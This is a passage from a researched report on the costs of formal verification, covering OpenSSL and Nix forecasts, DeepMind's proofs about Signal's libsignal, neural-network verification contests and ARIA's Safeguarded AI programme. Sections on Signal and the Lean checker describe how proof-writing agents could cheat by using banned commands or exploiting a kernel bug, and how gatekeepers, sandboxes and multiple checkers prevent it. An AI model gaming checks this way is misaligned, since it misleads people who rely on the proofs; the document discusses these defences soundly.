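The seL4 team's data suggest that proof effort can grow with the square of size instead. If so, OpenSSL would cost between about $9 million and $48 million. The cost depends on how far its parts can be proved separately. Cryptographic libraries divide up fairly well, since the code for one algorithm rarely changes the data of another. But OpenSSL has more than 200,000 lines, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay about what funders should support, treats projects below that size as the safer target.

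These estimates are also for proofs that OpenSSL doesn't crash, and a library that never crashes could still accept a forged certificate. Proving that OpenSSL implements its protocols correctly would need specifications for all of them, which would cost more than the fuzz tests did.

The forecast for Nix depends much more on future progress. If proofs cost $220,000 per million instructions in October 2026, $134 million would buy proofs for about 610 million instructions. The collection has more than 100,000 packages, so this would cover only about 6,000 instructions per package, a third the size of the 18,000-instruction program. Some packages contain no machine code, but many are far larger than 6,000 instructions.

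If the price halves whenever capability doubles, a two-month doubling time gives seven halvings between October 2026 and December 2027, so each dollar would buy 128 times as much proof. The budget would then cover about 780,000 instructions per package, which is much more believable. The forecast is therefore optimistic almost entirely because of the trend. The next table shows what the same proofs would cost at the end of 2027 if the price fell more slowly.

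| Time for the price to halve | Total fall in price | Cost of the Nix proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 128-fold | $134 million |
| 3 months | 25-fold | $680 million |
| 4 months | 11-fold | $1.5 billion |
| 6 months | 5-fold | $3.4 billion |
| No fall | None | $17 billion |

A halving time of four months would still be extremely fast for most industries, but it would make the project 11 times as expensive. Prices also may not fall as fast as capability grows. A model that can verify programs twice as large doesn't necessarily verify small ones for half the money, especially if its developer charges more for it.

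Programs usually combine many libraries in the same memory, where a bug in one can corrupt the data of the others. If a program uses 20 libraries and each independently has a 95% chance of having a proof, the chance that all 20 have one is only 36%. In practice, the gaps would be concentrated in the code that is hardest to prove, which would tend to be left until last. This includes large multi-threaded programs such as web browsers, databases and the software that serves AI models.

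Keeping the proofs valid would also cost money. Nix packages change all the time, and a new compiler version can change the machine code of thousands of them at once, even if nobody has edited their source. Repairing the Safe wallet's proofs after compiler changes took 3% to 60% of the original effort. If the same range held here, one compiler upgrade across the collection would add between $4 million and $80 million to the total cost.

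## AlphaProof Code and Signal: the cost of stating what to prove

The theorems about Claude's 123 libraries needed almost no new specification, but a messaging app's guarantees are much harder to write down. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that its researchers had used to prove some of these guarantees for libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in Signal. The project is a good test of Tolmach and Klaus's claim that specification has replaced proof as the bottleneck.

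### What Signal promises its users

Two people who start a conversation on Signal first need a shared secret key. Signal's handshake, PQXDH, lets them agree on a key even if one of them is offline. It combines an older method of agreeing on keys, which a large quantum computer could break, with a newer one that should resist such computers. Another mechanism, the Triple Ratchet, then keeps changing the key during the conversation.

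In a simple ratchet, each phone computes the next key from the current one with a one-way function, k₂ = H(k₁), and deletes k₁. Someone who steals k₂ can compute k₃ but can't work backwards to k₁, so earlier messages stay secret. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. To protect later messages too, the phones regularly exchange new random material and mix it into the key. A thief who copied only the old key lacks this material and loses access. This is called post-compromise security. Signal also promises authentication, which means a message that seems to come from a contact really does.

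These descriptions are too loose to prove. They don't settle which keys the attacker can steal, or when. A more exact version of forward secrecy would read roughly like this:

If an attacker gets a phone's keys only after both phones have deleted the key for message m, the attacker learns nothing about m.

"Learns nothing" needs a definition too, and cryptographers use two. Symbolic proofs treat encryption as a perfect lock that only the right key opens, and ask whether an attacker who controls the network can ever get the message. In computational proofs, the attacker is any program with realistic computing power. It picks two messages, receives one of them in encrypted form and guesses which it was. The theorem limits how much better than chance the guess can be, typically with a bound like this:

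|Pr(correct guess) − 1/2| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

Each ε is the chance of breaking one of the building blocks, such as the one-way function. The proof assumes these chances are tiny.

VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports ten theorems about libsignal. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational theorems cover secrecy, authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security against attackers with ordinary computers. A separate symbolic theorem covers the handshake's secrecy against a future quantum computer.

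### From a security goal to an accepted proof

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a process that starts with the specification. DeepMind's researchers worked with several AI models to translate Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every statement. The agents could draft specifications but not approve them.

The team then needed a mathematical model of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that most phones use. The model defines how each instruction changes the processor's state. For example, an ADD instruction puts the sum of two registers into a third and wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴. The team linked libsignal to a small command-line program, compiled the result with the standard Rust compiler and reasoned about the resulting instructions, so the theorems, like those for the 123 libraries, don't depend on the compiler being correct.

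Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs without human guidance. A gatekeeping step accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. According to AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026), this step replays each proof in a fresh environment. It also bans the Lean commands "sorry", which marks a gap to fill in later, and "native_decide", which runs compiled code and accepts the result without the kernel checking the reasoning.

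These precautions stop agents from cheating, as limits on editing do in proof repair. The system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) freezes the wording of the theorem and allows only assumptions from an approved list. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes a similar system that runs the agent in a sandbox and audits the assumptions behind each proof.

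The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine model, or 250 lines of proof for each line that people have to trust. (The web summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, DeepMind's announcement, has "over three million lines", perhaps from an earlier count.)

Antipov (2026) reports in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* that the code is 560 kilobytes. An AArch64 instruction is four bytes, so this is at most about 140,000 instructions, with 46 lines of proof for each. The 18,000-instruction program in Claude's project needed 33 lines per instruction just to show that it never crashes. Proving security therefore didn't take many more lines per instruction than ruling out crashes, and the larger difference was in the specification.

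### The test on old bugs

A specification can be so weak that even a broken program satisfies it. To check for this, the DeepMind team took two real bugs that Signal had fixed long before and put them back into test copies of the program. In both cases, AlphaProof Code proved that the program violated one of the symbolic theorems, so those theorems can rule out at least some faulty code. But two bugs are a small sample, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the test provides less evidence about the computational theorems.

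The team found no new vulnerabilities in the current code, probably in part because specialists had already examined Signal's design closely. In *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* (2023), Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues used two verification tools on the handshake, found some issues and worked with Signal to improve it. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how the verification company Cryspen worked with Signal on the quantum-resistant part of the ratchet from the start of its design.

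This earlier work had already made a serious flaw in Signal less likely, which left less risk for the new proofs to remove. It also saved DeepMind work, because other people had spent years working out what Signal's security should mean. A company with a new product would have to do more of that work itself.

### What the proofs and the review cost

AI Founders, citing The Register, reports that five people worked on the project for four weeks, which is at most 20 person-weeks. The paper has nine authors, so this estimate may leave some work out. Google didn't disclose the computing cost, but it told WIRED that the method is computationally demanding.

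At the rate of 460 tokens per line from Anthropic's Fermat project, 6.5 million lines would take roughly 3 billion tokens and cost about $30,000 at $10 per million tokens. If DeepMind's agents discarded the same share of their lines as Claude did on the 123 libraries, the cost would be about $166,000. Google's remark suggests the higher figure is the safer guess, and even that could be too low.

The cost of reviewing the 26,000 trusted lines depends on how fast an expert can read them. The reading speeds in the next table are assumptions, as is the rate of $200 an hour for someone who understands both Lean and cryptography.

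| Assumed reading speed | Hours for one reader | Cost, one reader | Cost, two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 130 | $26,000 | $52,000 |
| 50 lines an hour | 520 | $104,000 | $208,000 |
| 10 lines an hour | 2,600 | $520,000 | $1,040,000 |

The slowest reading speed is probably too slow for this project. Twenty person-weeks are about 800 hours, so a team that did nothing but read would have needed to cover 33 lines an hour to read everything once. It could have read more slowly if people outside the team did some of the reviewing, or if part of the machine model already existed. Fifty lines an hour seems a reasonable middle estimate, though the team may have read faster because it also had to write the specifications and run the agents.

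People may have had more to read. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes DeepMind as saying that agents audited the proof and flagged "just one percent of the codebase" for people to look at again. If that means 1% of the proof, reading those 65,000 lines at 50 lines an hour would take 1,300 hours and cost $260,000. Five people couldn't have read that much at that rate in four weeks.

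One careful reading at the middle speed costs about as much as the proofs. This supports a weaker version of the bottleneck claim, that specification wasn't clearly the larger expense for Signal but is likely to become so. If the price of proof halves three times, which would take six months at the rate Theorem expects, the proofs would cost $4,000 to $21,000. The review would still cost $104,000 unless AI also makes reviewers faster.

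People already do much less of the work of writing proofs. A talk by Lean describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify part of Move, a programming language for smart contracts. The work produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, or about 1,400 a day, and would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies. A few months later, DeepMind's team averaged 65,000 lines per person per day. Lines are a crude measure, but padding alone is unlikely to explain a 45-fold difference.

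Proof can still be the bottleneck elsewhere. In November 2026, the best model on TLAPS-Bench proved fewer than half of the properties, although the benchmark's developers had already written the specifications. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of AlphaProof Code's developers, told WIRED that there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all software.

### When the theorem leaves something out

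The theorems about Signal don't cover group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation or the use of one account on several devices. They also leave out side channels (leaks through things like timing and power use) and deniability (nobody can later prove who wrote a message). Ganglani (2026) adds in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* that nobody checked for crashes or memory leaks. A user who reads that Signal is "verified" could easily assume that all of this was checked.

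Ganglani also writes that a wrong specification makes a proof worthless. That is too strong when the specification is merely incomplete. A proof of forward secrecy in one-to-one chats is valuable even if there is no proof for group chats.

A theorem is automatically true if its conditions can never occur. Suppose somebody mixes up two times in the statement of forward secrecy, so that it applies only if a phone deletes a key before creating it. No phone does this, so the theorem would be true of every program, including one that sends all messages unencrypted, and Lean would accept the proof.

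Testing on old bugs helps with this problem, because no program can violate a theorem whose conditions never occur. An AI can also try to prove the opposite of a statement. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* reports that Mistral's Leanstral does this with properties it fails to prove. This catches false statements before anybody spends more money on them, but it can't catch a statement whose conditions never occur, because such a statement is true.

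### When the formal statement and the prose disagree

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen raise the further objection that a formal statement can differ, sometimes only slightly, from the prose it stands for. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose a protocol should accept a message only if its number n is within 1,000 of the last number m, and somebody writes this as n − m ≤ 1,000. If the last message was number 5,000, the English rule rejects an old copy of message 3, but the formal rule accepts it because 3 − 5,000 is zero.

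Mistakes of this kind are dangerous because proof exposes only one of the two types. If a specification demands too much, the agents can't prove that the code meets it, and somebody investigates, but if it demands too little, the proof gets easier and nobody notices. Suppose reviewers miss an average of one mistake of the second type in every 10,000 lines, and the mistakes are independent. The 26,000 trusted lines would then contain 2.6 such mistakes on average, and the chance of having none would be only about 7%. The rate is invented, but the example shows why a longer specification is more likely to contain a mistake that nobody notices.

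Some recent AI-written proofs in mathematics show that people can get a theorem proved without understanding it. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) asked Claude to formalise a paper in financial mathematics, a field Traytel claims to be "quite clueless" about. Claude took three weeks and wrote over 100,000 lines of Isabelle. The main theorem's statement is complicated, so someone who knows the field has to judge whether it matches the original paper. Traytel had a family connection to someone who could do this, a second cousin who co-wrote that paper.

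Shorter statements are easier to check. *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026) describes using AI to prove a 50-year-old conjecture in Lean without understanding the mathematics. The conjecture is about the omnific integers, an extension of the whole numbers that includes infinite ones. It is that if ab = cd, then there are omnific integers e, f, g and h with a = ef, b = gh, c = eg and d = fh. A few people who knew both Lean and the field could look at the formal version and confirm that it seemed right, but a quick look would not be enough for 26,000 lines.

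Engineers can make the reviewer's job easier by running a formal model and the real system on the same inputs and comparing the results, as in the separate project to translate CPython into Lean. They can also have two people formalise the same prose separately and ask an AI to prove that the two versions agree, which works unless both people misread the prose in the same way. Only the final theorem and the definitions it depends on need this checking, as in the xv6 project. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes an automatic job that reports every assumption behind that theorem, so a new assumption is easy to spot.

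### When the checker itself has a bug

All of this assumes that Lean's kernel is correct, but it had a bug until a fix in July 2026. An honest mathematician would have been very unlikely to run into that bug. Thousands of agents that try everything they can to get a proof accepted are more likely to find such a bug, even if none intends to deceive anyone.

The usual reply is to run several checkers written by different people. A false proof then has to exploit a bug in every checker, which is much harder, though the July case showed it is possible. The kernel is also small compared with the proofs it checks, so finding and fixing a bug there protects every later proof.

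Checker bugs are also easy to recover from. After fixing one, the developers only have to run the old proofs again. At 100 lines a second, the same guess as before, one processor core could recheck all 6.5 million lines in about 18 hours. If the specification is wrong, the agents may have to write a new proof, and the experts have to review the new wording. Wrong specifications are therefore harder to recover from, and they are probably more common.

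### Specifications that many developers can share

A specification costs less per project when several projects use it. The AArch64 model isn't specific to Signal, so anyone verifying another program for the same processors could reuse it. If it makes up half of the 26,000 lines, the next project would save $52,000 of review at the middle speed. SymCrypt takes reuse further, because Microsoft bases its specifications on standards that cryptographers have already debated. If 100 companies shared one $104,000 review, each would pay about $1,000.

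Signal itself can also reuse its specification. The theorems apply to version 0.105.4 of libsignal, and each new version needs a new proof. But as long as the protocol stays the same, the experts don't have to review the security goals again. If repairs cost 4% to 9% as much as the original proof, as they did after source changes to the Safe wallet, the proof for each new version would cost between $1,200 and $15,000.

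AI developers can get some of these savings for encryption or a sandbox, but less easily for an agent's permissions, which differ between companies. Specifying harm in the physical world would be harder still, since there is no published standard to copy.

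## Neural networks: the cost of proving something about the model itself

Programmers wrote the source code of software like Signal's to a plan. A neural network's behavior instead comes from numerical weights, or parameters, which training adjusts automatically without anyone deciding what each one is for. Researchers can still prove theorems about a network because it is only a long calculation, but so far they have mostly done this for image classifiers and small control networks.

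### Robustness near one input

An image classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest one. Changes too small for a person to notice can make it pick a different label. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the standard definition of robustness for a picture x whose correct label is y:

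For every picture x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each colour value, y scores higher than every other label.

With ε = 2/255, each colour value can move up or down by as many as two of its 255 steps. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values, so the theorem covers about 10²¹⁴⁷ pictures. That is far too many to test, but they are all near-copies of one photograph. Each new photograph needs its own proof, so a camera that takes one every second would require a proof every second.

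### Why exact verification is hard

Most of the networks in this research use ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a verifier has fixed which neurons are on, meaning that their totals are positive, the rest is linear arithmetic. But n neurons have 2ⁿ possible on-off patterns.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. So no known method is fast in every case, and any such method would also give fast solutions to many other famously hard problems.

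One of those problems is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A ReLU network can encode it. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 0 when this clause holds and 1 when it fails. Subtracting one such neuron per clause from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The network also has to rule out values between 0 and 1, which it can do with ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), since this is zero only when a is 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach 1 could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

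*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes 100 test questions built in roughly this way, with up to 100 variables each. Three verifiers solved all of them, so the worst case isn't typical.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases. That proof may be too long to write down, unlike proofs about ordinary programs, which are hard to find but easy to check.

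### Bound propagation and branching

Verifiers avoid most of the cases by calculating bounds. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the output a + b. (This changes one sign in an example from Katz and colleagues' paper.) The property to prove might be that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest value through the network. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the output between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose because it ignores that a and b can't both be positive.

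The verifier can then branch, which means splitting the problem on the sign of one neuron's input. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then a is 0 and the output is also at most 1. Both bounds are below 1.5, so the property holds.

A better bound can make the split unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, a is never above the line (x + 1)/2 and b is never above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels out and the output is at most 1. The best tools compute linear bounds like these on graphics processors and split only where the bounds are still too loose. The choice of neuron to split matters a lot, and Davis (2026) reports consistent speedups from lookahead, which tries out possible splits before choosing one.

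### How large a network can be

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues verified properties of an early prototype that used 45 networks of 300 ReLU neurons each. One property was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. Each network has only five inputs, all with a physical meaning, so engineers could define this property precisely. The theorem covers a range of flight conditions, not just inputs close to one example.

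Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days, and some never finished. By 2025, three tools could solve all 186 standard verification problems for these networks within 116 seconds per problem.

Those tools competed in VNN-COMP, a yearly contest that runs every verifier on the same questions and on cloud machines of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The time limits averaged 141 seconds per question. At an assumed $2.50 per machine-hour, the whole track would cost at most $330, or about 10 cents a question, so the computing costs very little where automatic verification works.

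The 94% figure makes current tools look more capable than they are, though, because people choose questions that the tools have some hope of answering. The 2025 results for individual sets of questions give a better idea of the tools' limits.

| Networks (2025 contest) | Parameters | Time limit per question | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advice | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
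| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |
| Image networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| Image network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | At most 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the verifier resolved every query about it. Some of those queries allowed only a single pixel to change, so most of the network's neurons could vary only a little. The difficulty of verification therefore depends less on a network's size than on how much of the input can change.

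Transformers, the design behind today's language models, did worst for their size, even though they had been made shallow and narrow and one standard operation had been replaced with an easier one. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of pictures correctly. However, the test excluded questions that a simpler method could answer, so the verifier would do better on a random sample of pictures.

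Developers rarely publish the size of their newest models, but GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. That is about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as the larger of the two transformers.

Language also makes the property harder to state, because a paraphrase isn't a small numerical change. In safeNLP, one set of questions in the contest, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier must then determine whether a network with 128 hidden neurons gives the same label to every point in a box drawn around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. There are two such networks, one that recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot and one that recognises medical questions. In 2025, α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 questions, but 647 of the answers were counterexamples. Even a proof would cover only the box, so a new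 paraphrase might fall outside it, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers.

### Verifiers that nobody has verified

Most of these results don't meet the standard that seL4 or Signal had to meet. Verifiers usually report "proved" without producing a proof that a separate program can check, so anyone relying on the result has to trust the whole verifier. The contest's organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

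In 2025, the organisers included 50 properties with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but two other tools wrongly reported 12 and 18 of the properties as proved. Rounding also causes problems, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the networks run on rounded ones. The organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another.

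Researchers can instead prove the verifier itself correct, as in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this verifier's certified accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points below the best unverified result. On CIFAR-10 it was about 30 points behind the most advanced networks, apparently because the verifier can handle only simple networks, which aren't good enough at the task.

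### The tax in lost accuracy

Developers can make verification easier by training a network for it. Certified training calculates interval bounds as the network learns and penalises the network when they are too loose to guarantee the right label. This gradually tightens the bounds but also makes the network less accurate.

Melis and colleagues measured this by training pairs of networks with the same seven-layer design. They trained the first network, the teacher, on the most damaging small changes to pictures that an attack program could find. They trained the second with interval bounds as well, and had it imitate the teacher's answers. A picture counts towards certified accuracy if the network labels it correctly and a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label.

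| Pictures and ε | Accuracy of the teacher | Accuracy of the certifiable network | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

Making a network certifiable barely reduces its accuracy on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller ε, the error rate nearly doubles, from 11% to 21%. With the larger ε, the certifiable network gets almost half of the images wrong even without an attack. The full loss of accuracy is larger, because the teacher networks had already lost some accuracy in exchange for resistance to attacks, while good ordinary networks get well over 95% of CIFAR-10 right.

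Progress is also slow. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the new method's certified accuracy was only about half a percentage point above the 64.60% of the best earlier method in the comparison.

A developer who relies on testing would probably choose the teacher, which was both more accurate and harder to attack. At 2/255, a strong set of attacks failed on 72.41% of pictures with the teacher and on 68.39% with the certifiable network. Yet α,β-CROWN couldn't prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten pictures, even with 1,000 seconds for each. A proof gives assurance against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but few customers would accept twice as many everyday mistakes to get it.

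Methods that add random noise work on larger pictures. They typically run a network on many noisy copies of a picture and take a vote. This adds to the running cost and gives a statistical guarantee instead of an exact proof. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 72.3% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs, and 32.7% certified accuracy for fairly large changes.

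### Compact proofs

Robustness proofs mostly treat a network as an arbitrary calculation. Another approach is to work out how the network does its job and use that explanation to shorten the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach on a small transformer that reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. The transformer's average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%, and the researchers aimed to prove a lower limit on that figure.

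The brute-force proof runs the transformer on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

By studying the weights, the researchers found that the transformer pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of one multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a number ten higher than another gets roughly 230,000 times as much. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They therefore had to check only simple sequences, made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the transformer is right on the relevant simple sequences, it is also right on the more complicated ones.

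| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Simple sequences only | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Most compact type, best version | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The proof about simple sequences is four million times shorter than brute force and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step shortens the proof by only another factor of 16 and weakens the guarantee by 25 points. The guarantee weakens because the proof has to assume the worst about every part of the transformer that the explanation leaves out.

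These worst cases add up quickly. Suppose a calculation has 100 small errors, each of at most 0.01. If they are random and independent, they largely cancel out, and the total is typically no more than about 0.1. A proof that can't show they cancel must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues found that simplifying several of the transformer's matrices separately made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation, and suggest settling for guarantees about typical behavior.

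The method does make maintenance easier, because the general argument holds for any weights and a developer who retrains the network only has to repeat the calculation. The proofs gave similar results on 151 separately trained transformers. If training had produced a different mechanism, the theorem would still have been true, but the guaranteed accuracy could have been close to zero.

Later work has used compact proofs mainly to judge explanations of how models work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a faithful explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof, and it cites follow-up studies from 2024 and 2025. This is useful for research, but it is far from a guarantee about a product.

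### Would better AI provers help?

AI has already made verifiers cheaper to build. Two people at Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 contest, in two months with Claude Code. It answered 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research at several universities. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. AI agents could also prove a verifier correct, which is ordinary software verification, or look for explanations that make compact proofs possible. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and agents could try far more.

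But AI mainly speeds up the search for a proof, and search helps only if there is a proof short enough to find. A program usually works for reasons that its programmers had in mind, such as seL4's rule that every ready task is in a queue. Most parsers contained reasons of this kind, which is why Claude could prove that parsers never crash. Training doesn't necessarily leave such reasons in a network. If the shortest proof about a 300-neuron network had to consider all 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, no prover could write it. Some true statements about ReLU networks have no short proof unless two classes of problems, NP and co-NP, turn out to be the same, which would surprise most complexity theorists.

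Nobody knows how many useful statements about real networks are like this. Melis and colleagues' certifiable networks show that training can produce networks with short proofs, and the four-number transformer had a fairly short proof without special training. This gives some hope that capable models also contain mechanisms simple enough to explain. But the parts nobody can explain were enough to spoil the most compact proofs for a one-layer transformer, and a frontier model has far more of them.

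A better prover also can't supply the missing specification of "aligned". Robustness is a poor substitute, because a model can give the same harmful answer to every version of a question. One workaround is to let a second network define the property. The VNN-COMP contest includes a network that draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. Verifiers have to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. In 2025, three tools solved all 21 of these problems, for networks with up to 68 million parameters. But if the second network misjudges the distance, the vehicle can be in the wrong place even though the theorem is true.

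A network that judged whether a chatbot's answers were harmful would have the same weakness, and the chatbot's developer would have to trust that network without a proof. For now, it is more practical to specify what a single output or action must not do, and to check the output or action instead of the network.

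## The Safeguarded AI programme: AI that must prove its actions safe

Guaranteed safe AI, the design that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, checks each action instead of the network. An AI that nobody has to trust proposes an action and supplies a certificate, such as a proof, that the action is safe. A gatekeeper, which can be a much simpler program, checks the certificate and blocks the action if the check fails. Because the certificate is about the action's effects on the world, somebody first has to build a world model, a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world. The main dispute is whether people can build one, and at what cost.

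### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would give. A neural network's learned simulator, which nobody can inspect, ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, even if AI wrote them, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. One system can combine these, with an exact model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

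Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a safety specification. It limits the harm that the AI adds, roughly like this:

P(someone is injured who would not have been if the AI had done nothing) ≤ p

People still have to define "injured" and choose p.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept some kinds of systematic search in place of a proof or a bound on the probability of harm, if the verifier can calculate how much it has left unsearched.

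The check is the same whichever AI proposed the action, so a developer who retrains the AI doesn't need a new proof about its weights. Thorough testing, by contrast, has to start again with each new model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the "safety tax" to fall because developers can spread the cost of specifications and verification methods over many AI systems.

Tegmark and Omohundro had already made a more sweeping proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023), based on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Under this scheme, a program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running it. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce such checks everywhere, with chips that run only compliant programs and drones that fly only with a proof of safety. A terrorist who used AI to design and spread a virus would face a check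 at every stage. The checks would take few resources, since a program that can check proofs in all of mainstream mathematics needs only 300 lines of Python.

They also expect that the most powerful programs in use will generally not be neural networks. A network would discover how to do a task, and other AI would turn its method into ordinary code with a proof. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* gives a toy example. An automated tool studied a network that had learned to add numbers and rewrote its method in Python, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Nobody has done this for a language model, and a company that had to give up neural networks would lose most of what its customers pay for. The gatekeeper design would sacrifice less of that value because it keeps the network and restricts only what its output can do.

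### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as director. Its budget is now £59 million. Mathematicians and programmers would build a language for world models and software to check certificates. A machine-learning group would train a controller for a complex system in simulation, and show that it outperformed uncertified alternatives while meeting a proved safety bound. Other teams would then deploy such controllers.

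The candidate domains included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile-phone networks. Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understand and can predict, where the difficulty is mainly the number of components, and where unreliability currently keeps people from using AI. Nine teams received funding for this work in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

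Dalrymple set a surprisingly low bar for competitiveness. AI with guarantees might need to deliver only 5% of the value of unconstrained AI, provided that within 15 years it also made the world safe enough to lift the restriction. Suppose two rival powers agree to wait T years, earn a share a of the unconstrained value during the wait, and earn all of it afterwards. If g is the value today of £1 in a year's time, the share of the total value they keep is

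gᵀ + (1 − gᵀ) × a

At Dalrymple's discount rate of 5.33%, waiting ten years with AI worth 16.9% as much as unconstrained AI preserves 66% of the value, and waiting 15 years with AI worth 5% as much preserves 49%. If unconstrained AI is dangerous enough, each side does best by keeping the agreement, as long as it expects the other to do the same. But this threshold applies to a treaty. In an open market, a company whose product was worth 5% as much as its rival's would have few customers.

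ARIA later dropped the parts of the programme that would have tested competitiveness most directly. In late 2025 it cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand before choosing a team. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for physical applications.

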